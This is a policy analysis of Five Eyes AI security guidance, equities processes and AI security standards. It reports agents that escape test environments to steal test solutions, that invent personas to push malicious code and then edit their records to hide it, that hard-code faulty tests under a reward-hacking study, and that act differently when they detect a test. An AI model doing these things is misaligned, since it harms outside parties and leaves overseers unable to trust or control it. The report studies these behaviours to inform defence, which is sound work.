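The agencies use several ideas from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, to describe agents that cause trouble while pursuing their assigned goals.

Specification gaming means meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. If updates take ten minutes in a 30-day month, disabling them raises uptime from 99.977% to 100% but leaves the server open to attack. The agencies recommend building security constraints into the goal. For this server, the operator could count planned updates as uptime and every overdue update as a failure.

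The agencies also claim that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", for example by misrepresenting their actions to avoid a shutdown or by hiding vulnerabilities they have found. They add that agents may change their conduct during an evaluation. They cite nothing for either claim, and their reading list consists mainly of official guidance, standards and security frameworks. This is a pity, because a security manager who has never heard of such behaviour is most likely to doubt this part of the document.

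Evidence for some of the guidance appeared within three months. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the solution to the test. This was apparently the break-in in July that Hugging Face had disclosed. It was also a case of specification gaming, since the test was supposed to measure skill and the models tried to obtain the solution instead.

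The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The agent had invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

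Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people, and AISI had given it internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent treated the people it contacted as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional test. The incident is good evidence that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a task, but it provides very little evidence of how often an agent working in an accounts department would do so.

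Neither incident settles whether agents behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them, and for a buyer this may be the most important of the agencies' claims. Suppose a company runs 300 tests and sees no failure. By a standard rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

3 / 300 = 1%

but only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the tests. If the agent can recognise a test, the 1% applies to tests. The agencies suggest varying the conditions, such as the timing and the presence of other agents, which makes tests harder to recognise. They also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible".

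### Agents that check other agents

Because people are too slow to check everything, the agencies recommend using agents to check other agents. Redundant agents should validate one another's outputs, and a second agent should compare new tasks with policy before the first agent starts them. Approval by several agents is enough for actions with moderate stakes, but a person must also approve those with high stakes. However, the agencies also list the risk that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and their "consensus mechanisms".

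*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some idea of which of these the agencies should worry about. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with a mistake in one of the tests. In a simplified example, the test expects a program that adds two numbers to return 5 when given 2 and 2. An honest program fails this test, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

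Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The figures below are all for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
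| Nothing but the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that a reviewing agent had almost always rejected | 34% |

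The last row comes closest to what the agencies recommend. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it went on to cheat, even though they ran on the same model as the reviewer.

This is less damaging to the agencies' advice than it sounds, provided that the reviewer also checks the workers. If it caught their cheats equally well, the share of all tasks in which a cheat got through would be about

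0.34 × 1/172 ≈ 0.002

or one in 500. Checks between agents therefore seem worth having where every piece of work must pass before anyone uses it. They offer much less protection where the verdict is just a note in a file that the whole team reads. Rejected work should probably stay out of that file, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removing it stops the spread.

A weak check may be worse than none. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. The statement was true and sounds harmless, and many companies would put something like it in an agent's instructions.

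Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in every network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheating agents after three rounds was only 12%. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents kept to the rule.

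The choice of model may matter more than the number of checkers. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results might differ for other work, such as approving invoices. Still, the warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after, so an organisation should give its agents a way to object before a check approves the work. The agencies also want operators to monitor agents' reasoning, but a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

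### "Only" low-risk tasks

The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It comes a few paragraphs after their opening statement that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". In the conclusion, they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks will follow. CISA left the restriction out of its announcement that day and wrote that agents were increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Much of the document would also be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks. For example, they would hardly need to require human approval before an agent deletes critical records.

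There is a good argument for taking the restriction literally all the same. An agent pays for itself only if

s > p × L

where s is what it saves on each task, p is the chance that it causes serious harm, and L is the cost of that harm. Suppose it saves £5 a task. If the worst it can do costs £500, it is worth using as long as it goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and 300 tests without a failure are enough to support that. If the worst it can do costs £100,000, the limit is 1 in 20,000, and by the same rule of thumb the company needs 60,000 tests without a failure. Even then the tests don't cover an attacker who has studied the agent and can choose the moment. Nobody has a good estimate of p, so the sensible course is to keep L small. The agencies add that an organisation might do better to abolish a repetitive, low-value process than to automate it.

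The case against limiting agents to low-risk tasks and non-sensitive information is that organisations are already going further. Crowell & Moring cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, while only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for them. Some of those agents will probably handle sensitive information. Even a calendar assistant, one of the agencies' examples, has access to information about who is meeting whom. The agencies define neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive", so a company that wants to go ahead can decide that its project qualifies. A company that reads the advice strictly may ignore the rest of the document because it seems to forbid the project.

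Cyber defence is the hardest case because almost nothing in it is low-risk or non-sensitive. On 24 July, twelve weeks after the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand the agents' autonomy and privileges as confidence grows. The directorate had apparently led the joint guidance, but it dropped the word "only" from this notice, even though the notice responded to the OpenAI incident, which was a new reason to keep it.

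The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* goes further. In one scenario, a company's own testers give an AI model "relatively broad permissions" and details of the network's design, access rights and known weaknesses, so it can work out how an attacker might combine them. The model only analyses this data and may not count as an agent, but few collections of data are more sensitive, and the joint guidance warned in particular against broad access to sensitive data. The paper also suggests letting AI carry out several incident responses in parallel at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions.

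The Australians have a point. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies had warned in June that attackers would soon have much better AI, and a defender who waits for a meeting before disconnecting an infected laptop may lose the network. But mistakes are more harmful for defenders than for attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another one, whereas a hospital whose defensive agent crashes a server suffers the kind of harm the agent was meant to prevent. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September 2026, also assumes that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can, but it identifies many things they can do with it.

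The disagreement shrinks if risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as on its task. An agent that drafts replies to suppliers for an employee to send is fairly low-risk, but the same agent is no longer low-risk if it can send the replies itself and change bank details. In cyber defence, an organisation could let an agent disconnect a laptop without approval, because someone can reconnect it five minutes later. The agent would still need a person's approval to restore a system or roll back data, as the Australian Signals Directorate requires. The agencies' test of impact, likelihood and reversibility supports this reading much better than the word "only" does.

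## What the agencies publish and what they keep secret

Nearly everything in the joint guidance was already public, even though five of the seven agencies behind it gather foreign intelligence or belong to an organisation that does.

### Where the April 2024 advice came from

NSA and its partners listed 19 works at the end of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, and anyone can read all of them.

| Kind of work | Number | Examples |
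|---|---|---|
| Earlier advice from the signatory agencies | 9 | The 2023 guidelines; an NSA paper on zero trust; Canadian rules for network zones |
| Standards and frameworks from other US government bodies | 2 | NIST's framework for managing AI risk |
| Catalogues and checklists from non-profit groups | 3 | ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE |
| Academic and think-tank research | 2 | A paper on red teaming for generative AI |
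| Company pages | 3 | Hugging Face's page on safetensors; Google's AI security framework |

Both pieces of research are about red teaming, and the title of one asks whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater". The agencies cited it in support of hiring outside experts to test AI systems, but didn't mention this doubt. Only one of the 19 titles refers to a real attack, and it belongs to a blog post from the consultancy Wavestone. In their own text, the agencies name no attacker and describe no incident. They write in general terms that hostile actors "may seek to co-opt" AI systems.

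The later documents also draw on public material. The costs given for poisoning a dataset come from Carlini and colleagues, and the agencies invented the scenarios in the agent guidance. The most likely exception is the May 2026 document's uncited claim about strategic deception, but AI companies and independent researchers had already published experiments on the subject, so the agencies didn't need a secret source. None of the six documents seems to contain a finding that was new to the public.

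The guidance still has value because the agencies chose among public ideas and put their authority behind the ones they chose. A security manager could have found the 19 works in a week, but might not have known which to trust or how to persuade a finance director to pay for the measures in them.

### Practices, warnings, test results and vulnerabilities

Government bodies publish several kinds of information about AI security, and an outsider can check some kinds much more easily than others.

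| Kind | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Two people must approve access to a model's weights | Whether the reasoning holds and the measure works |
| Warning | Chinese companies are distilling American models | Little, unless the agencies publish evidence |
| Test result | Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | The method and the figures |
| Vulnerability | A particular program runs code hidden in a model file | Everything, once the details are public |

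The six joint documents consist almost entirely of recommended practices, with some general warnings. More specific warnings tend to have fewer signatories. Two weeks before the September 2026 advisory on distillation, NSA joined the FBI and the Cyber National Mission Force, an American military unit, in warning about a Chinese hacking group called QTFY. Such a warning can reveal what an agency has been watching, and the named group may change its methods after reading it. Advice to encrypt files carries neither risk, which partly explains why five countries can agree on so much advice of this kind.

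### When one agency both attacks and defends

Signals intelligence agencies sometimes get into foreign computers through flaws that the maker doesn't know about. If an agency finds such a flaw in a popular phone and tells the maker, an update will protect everyone, including the people the agency wants to listen to. Keeping the flaw secret lets the agency go on listening, but it leaves its own citizens' phones open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

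The WannaCry worm of 2017 showed the harm the second choice can do. It spread through a flaw in Windows, using an attack tool that Microsoft said was stolen from the NSA. The worm led hospitals in England to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Governments use an equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), a charity that supports the NSA's museum, a review board considers the needs of defence, intelligence, law enforcement, commerce and international relations. If an agency discovers malicious activity involving a flaw that the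 board has considered, a new discussion must begin the next business day.

The decision to keep a flaw secret is supposed to be temporary, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process* notes that the US government may share the flaw with "other partners" in the meantime. The White House defended keeping some flaws secret as a way to act against very capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected.

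Britain's process became public in November 2018, when GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged that they don't disclose every vulnerability they find. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers each case, and a GCHQ board and the head of NCSC-UK provide further review. To keep a flaw secret, they must find a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to Tech Monitor. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees this process as well as GCHQ's use of its legal powers. The commissioner's office (IPCO) lists preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people involved in child sexual exploitation as possible benefits of keeping a flaw secret in *The Equities Process*.

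In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then technical director of NCSC-UK, described disclosure as the default and gave two possible reasons against it. One is an overriding intelligence case. The other, which is unrelated to spying, is that disclosure could make the product's users less secure, for example because nobody can update the product. This second reason became important in December 2026.

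Critics doubt that intelligence officials can judge such cases fairly. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objects that the people who decide come almost entirely from the intelligence community. Other departments can join the GCHQ board "as required", but the published process doesn't name them.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Levy argued against separating the two jobs because the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, while an independent NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good argument for giving defenders a say in the decisions, but a weaker one for letting an organisation with an interest in the outcome run the process.

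Much depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Let r be the chance that this happens in any one month. If r stays constant, the chance that the flaw remains secret for a year is

(1 − r)^12

If r is 2%, this is about 0.78, and a government might reasonably take the risk. If r is 15%, it is about 0.14. AI models that search for flaws probably raise r, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

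### Whether equities processes cover AI models

The US rules cover flaws in "information systems and technologies" that the public doesn't know about, and the British process covers flaws in technology. Neither definition mentions AI, but both are broad enough to include AI systems. An earlier US version, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), covered commercial products and systems, "to include both hardware or software". Model weights are a file of numbers and don't fit neatly under hardware or software, but a product that contains them would still be covered.

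It is harder to say what disclosure would achieve. Equities processes assume that the government can tell the maker about a flaw and that the maker will then fix it. The following hypothetical cases show where that assumption holds for AI.

| Weakness | Would the US definition cover it? | What disclosure could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A program for loading models runs hidden code | Yes | The developer fixes the program |
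| A phrase makes one company's chatbot reveal private training data | Probably | The company trains the model to resist the phrase, though other wordings may still work |
| A model that thousands of companies have downloaded contains a secret trigger | Probably | Users can stop using the model, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Language models in general are open to prompt injection | No, because this is already public | Nothing new |

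The American process also has exceptions. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Dark Reading in 2017 that flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements might never reach the board, and that such agreements were reportedly very common. This exception could matter more for AI than for other software, because a company that lets an agency test an unreleased model has good commercial reasons to demand confidentiality. A weakness the agency found in that model might then go unreviewed.

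The 2015 text shows how hard this subject is for allies to follow. It covers flaws that "foreign allies" disclose to the United States, but it was originally marked SECRET//NOFORN, which bars release to foreigners. Allied governments could therefore disclose a flaw under a policy they weren't allowed to read. By contrast, most of the joint AI guidance is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means it can be shared without restriction.

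### The case for openness and its limits

The argument for publishing security advice is that private companies own most AI systems, so agencies can't secure those systems themselves and have to persuade the owners to do it.

They could do that privately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote in December, "Yes, we were briefed on something." Private briefings work well when a few large companies can protect everyone else through automatic updates. They are much less useful for the aircraft parts manufacturer that runs a model on its own servers, because agencies can't brief every such company.

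There are also too many defenders to keep a secret. Suppose 50,000 organisations receive a confidential document, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it within a year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993

so the practical choice is between telling everyone and telling a few. The drawback is that advice written for 50,000 organisations won't fit any of them closely. An engineer at a private briefing can ask which of a model's intermediate states to log, but the reader of a PDF can't.

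Another premise is that attackers already know the basics. If all 19 sources are public, repeating them gives a competent attacker almost nothing. Official advice can still help less competent attackers by collecting scattered material and revealing which checks a careful target will make, as the rule for telling drift from an attack does. But a defence that fails once attackers have read about it is not very strong, and publishing it lets researchers point out the weakness. The premise doesn't justify publishing a working attack that nobody can yet stop, because attackers don't already know it.

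A more troubling objection is that the guidance could falsely reassure readers, who may assume that advice from intelligence agencies takes account of everything those agencies know. If an agency had a secret way to defeat one of the controls it recommends, it could still publish the same advice, and readers would have no way to tell. There is no evidence that this has happened with the AI guidance.

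Finally, open advice can shape standards, as the 2023 guidelines did in Britain and Europe. People who write standards need a text they can quote, criticise and adapt. One objection is that an agency that breaks codes has mixed motives when it helps to design them. In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had deliberately weakened a random number generator in a NIST standard. Outside cryptographers had been able to examine the design because it was public, and had warned about it years before. NIST later withdrew it. The case gives some reason to distrust intelligence agencies' advice on standards, and a stronger reason to insist that the advice be public.

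Official documents can also spread mistakes. Nine of the 19 works cited in the April 2024 guidance were the signatories' own, and an error in one document can be repeated in the next under more agencies' names. Outsiders could correct the agencies' overstatement about poisoning Wikipedia only because Carlini and colleagues had published their method.

Together, the premises strongly support making practices public. They are much less useful for deciding whether to publish a warning based on secret evidence or a flaw that has no fix. The agencies faced both problems in 2026.

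### The June 2026 call to action

Six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed the call to action *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), including both CISA and the NSA for the United States. They wrote that the most advanced AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", but did not say who anticipated this or what the expectations were. They also wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that adversaries were already using AI to move faster. They gave no measurement, incident or source for any of these claims.

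They also didn't specify what would happen within "months". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that advanced hacking abilities, then restricted to selected users, would become broadly available within the year. *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, an Agence France-Presse report published by CBS News, took it to mean that models would soon overcome existing cyber security know-how. The wording allows both readings, so it is unclear what would have proved the forecast wrong.

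The agencies could have used public facts to make a case that readers could check. In April, Anthropic had described its Mythos models' ability to find software flaws as unprecedented. CyberScoop put open models about six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. If that gap held for hacking, anyone could download a model with similar abilities between October and December. The agencies may have had better evidence that they couldn't publish. CyberScoop noted that they didn't specifically cite classified sources, so readers can't tell whether the warning drew on intelligence or on the news.

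The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models soon supported the general point, though no hostile user was behind it.

The weak evidence matters less because the recommended actions are ordinary and would help organisations even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The agency heads told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that "these actions are not new". The agencies would need much better evidence to ask companies for something expensive that made sense only if the forecast was right.

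### The December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

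The official messages seemed to conflict at first. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Both statements can be true because attackers can record encrypted data now and read it later. According to a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation has a problem if

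x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long it needs to replace its encryption, and z is how long attackers need before they can break the old encryption. If the aircraft parts manufacturer needs three years to switch and must keep its drawings secret for 15, the old encryption has to last 18 years. The new discoveries may have reduced z, but only people who know the details can judge by how much.

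Outsiders had to piece together hints. Prince told readers to assume that the warning applied to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind much of today's internet security. But the NSA's guidance suggests that some systems that can't yet upgrade may use 3,072-bit RSA temporarily. It also tells operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but doesn't state that anyone has broken them. A company with a limited budget can't tell from this which systems to replace first.

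Ollie Whitehouse of NCSC-UK confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. This is more than the agencies offered in June, because a named official vouched for a specific finding, though the public still has to take his word for it.

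What insiders are doing with their own systems may be the best evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. NCSC-UK kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems but issued a notice calling for urgent action within that timetable, and Whitehouse stressed that such deadlines "aren't optional". The difference may simply reflect how much faster two young technology companies can change their software than a power company can.

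Withholding the details was probably right, at least for a while. A maker can often fix an ordinary software flaw within weeks, and researchers can then publish it safely. But a weakness in widely used mathematics has no single maker to fix it, and the method must be replaced everywhere. Publishing the attack now could expose users who cannot protect themselves in time, which was Levy's second reason for keeping a flaw secret.

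The argument weakens with time, however, because other people's models will improve too. The companies themselves point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, and everyone else now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. If another government finds the same weaknesses, secrecy will mostly prevent defenders from learning about them. The companies also argue that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That works best when independent experts can check the attempts.

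Anthropic was more open about other cryptographic research the same week. It shared findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, with outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them. The difference is reasonable because Anthropic judged that those results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

The public doesn't know whether the December weaknesses went through the American equities process. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. In one respect, the NSA acted against its interest in spying, because faster adoption of new encryption will make any weakness in the old methods less useful to it. It could still exploit any such weakness against foreign targets that are slow to switch.

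NCSC-UK's position is also unclear. Townsend quotes an older promise that anything reported to the agency "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". But that promise presumably covers only reports from the public, and NCSC-UK learned of this discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

### How AI institutes publish their tests

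Government AI institutes, whose main work is testing models, have published more of the kind of evidence the June statement lacked. An international network of these institutes has run several joint tests. In a 2025 exercise, its members examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out hacking tasks, and they published their methods and results. The main aim was to improve the tests, so the results are a poor guide to which model is safest.

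Britain's AISI disclosed more in its report on the July 2026 incident. It gave the number of runs, named the models responsible, and said that a faulty prompt had made some of the tasks look impossible. Knowing about the prompt, readers can tell that the figures are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The Five Eyes agencies published nothing comparable to help readers judge the word "months".

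Comparing the agencies with institutes that test models is a little unfair, because the institutes create their own evidence, while an intelligence agency may have learned about an attacker from an informant or an intercepted message. Institutes also have to withhold some details, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to help with an attack. But the agencies could publish tests that involve no secret sources. For example, they could take a public model, measure how often prompt injection succeeds with and without their recommended controls, and include both numbers in the next joint document.

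### Allied access to the strongest models

An agency needs access to the models to run such tests, and little is public about which agencies have it. In June 2026, NCSC-NZ announced that it "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers, but didn't name the models or disclose the terms. AISI's tests that summer included Anthropic's Mythos 5, but AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry, so this doesn't establish what GCHQ can use.

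That same month, the US government used export controls to restrict access to one of Anthropic's models. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, attributes the controls to the State Department. CyberScoop describes them as a White House decision about Fable 5, prompted by a threat intelligence report from Amazon. Anthropic then shut down access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and called the decision a "misunderstanding".

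According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese models could already do what the Amazon report described. If so, the controls did little to keep those abilities from attackers, while legitimate users lost access to a newer model. The call to action was also awkwardly timed, because the agency heads urged organisations to use AI in their defences just after one of their governments had restricted one of the strongest models available.

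It is unclear whether Washington exempted allied governments or how long the controls lasted. They evidently didn't keep later versions out of allied countries altogether, since Anthropic had published the EU's required training-data summary for Fable 5.1 by early December. But the episode showed that the other four countries can lose access to an American model because of a decision they may have had no say in. Their agencies were in a similar position in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and NCSC-UK heard about them from the Americans.

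## Whether the guidance is followed and whether it works

Voluntary advice can fail in three ways. Organisations may never hear of it, they may hear of it and ignore it, or they may follow it and suffer just as many incidents as before. If all organisations face the same risk, the share of incidents that the advice prevents is

a × b × c

where a is the share of organisations that know the advice, b is the share of those that apply it, and c is the share of their incidents that applying it prevents. With invented values of 40%, 25% and 50%, the advice prevents 5% of incidents. Advice that halves the incidents at every organisation using it could therefore be almost invisible in national statistics.

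Nobody has to tell the agencies whether they have read or applied the joint documents, so much of the evidence on whether the guidance is followed and whether it works is indirect.

### Who knows the advice and who applies it

In the summer of 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for opinions on a draft code of practice for AI security. It had based the draft on the 2023 guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the department's plan and that between 83% and 90% supported each principle. But the respondents probably know more about AI security than most managers do, and they can approve of advice without following it. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary of the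 Code by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says there is a recognition that people still underestimate the security risks of AI, which suggests that awareness was lower outside this group.

Six dataset compilers added hashes after Carlini and colleagues alerted them, while three later datasets had none. Contacting people directly seems to have worked better than publishing, though the numbers are tiny and concern only one of the measures the agencies later recommended.

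Knowing the advice is not enough to prevent security failures. Anthropic and OpenAI both helped with the 2023 guidelines, under which providers should restrict the actions a model can trigger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. It is unclear from these cases whether the companies ignored the advice, applied it badly, or applied it well and found it insufficient.

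Public documents can also understate how well a developer follows the guidance. Under the British Code, developers should record the web address of each page they scrape and when they obtained it. The AI Accountability Lab found no developer that listed individual websites in its public summary of training data. However, the Code doesn't call for developers to publish these records, so a developer with a thin summary may still keep excellent records.

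### Whether following it prevents incidents

The six joint documents don't seem to include any comparison between organisations that follow the advice and organisations that don't. A good comparison would be expensive. Suppose 4% of companies suffer a serious AI incident in a year, and following the guidance cuts this to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about

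7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

companies in each group. They would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

Good logging could make the guidance look harmful. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies that follow the advice have a break-in, and 18 of them detect it from their logs. Among 100 companies that ignore the advice, 40 have a break-in but only 16 notice. A survey would find more break-ins among the companies that follow the advice, although they had half as many. Richer companies are also more likely to follow the advice, and they differ in many other ways.

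The evidence for individual controls is much better. For example, hash checks stop an attacker from swapping images after a dataset's release, and the 250-document study is strong evidence against relying on a large majority of clean data to protect a model from poisoned data. But an organisation applies dozens of controls together, and nobody can work out their combined effect from separate laboratory tests.

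An agency with too few staff to help everyone who asks could run a fair trial by choosing whom to help at random. CISA, for example, tests infrastructure operators' defences for free. If more water utilities ask for help with AI than it can serve, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could send the same testers to the utilities that got help and those that didn't, and count how many attacks succeed. Real break-ins would be a less reliable measure because some go unnoticed.

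### The British code of practice

The 2023 guidelines have come closest to becoming requirements through standards. DSIT's Code, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles in five phases. Four of the phases roughly match the stages in the 2023 guidelines, and the fifth covers the disposal of data and models.

The biggest change is that DSIT worded its provisions with "shall" or "should", as standards bodies do, whereas the Five Eyes agencies had described what a good provider does. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. But the Code is voluntary, so the only consequence of ignoring a "shall" is that an organisation can no longer claim to follow the Code.

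Most of the duties fall on three groups: developers, who create or adapt AI; system operators, who put it to use; and data custodians, who control the data. The furniture retailer with a customer-service assistant is a system operator and probably also a developer, because it built the assistant around someone else's model. The Code does not cover researchers whose systems nobody will deploy or, in most cases, companies that sell models without developing or deploying them. Excluding these sellers is awkward for a buyer who deals only with a reseller, although DSIT expects its separate codes on software and on cyber governance to cover such companies.

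Many respondents to the consultation wanted help applying the Code. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the department commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the implementation guide that now accompanies the Code.

### The European standard

DSIT always intended the Code to become an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the standard as based on both the 2023 guidelines and the British Code.

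ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard itself, keeps the 13 principles and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 only recommend. Some of the 2023 advice became a requirement and some did not:

| Subject | 2023 guidelines | European standard | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model files | Keep a hash of each file | Developers release hashes of the model components they share | Shall |
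| What the AI can reach | Restrict the actions a model can trigger | The AI gets only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall |
| Risks that nobody can remove | Tell users what they are accepting | Developers tell operators, who tell users | Shall |
| Major updates | Treat them as new versions | Developers repeat the security tests | Should |
| Customers' own tests | Let customers try changes in advance | Developers help operators respond, for example with early access | Should |

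The last two would take up developers' time at every major update, and both remained recommendations, as did hiring independent security testers. A separate provision requires some security testing of everything developers release, but lets them decide how much.

Human oversight is another weak spot. The agencies called it an essential prerequisite in the May 2026 agent guidance. The standard, which is five months older, only recommends that developers and operators make it possible, but requires them to build and verify technical measures to support it if they rely on it to control a risk.

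ETSI's standard cites the 2023 guidelines, the first document in the series, as a source for seven of its 13 principles. Its reference list omits all the later joint documents, including the two that the NSA led.

The deadlines in the standard apply to national standards bodies, not to companies. These bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia was early, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives 31 December 2025 as the date from which the Estonian version is valid. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Estonian entry lists "None" for related directives or regulations, which suggests that EN 304 223 did not have this status when Estonia adopted it.

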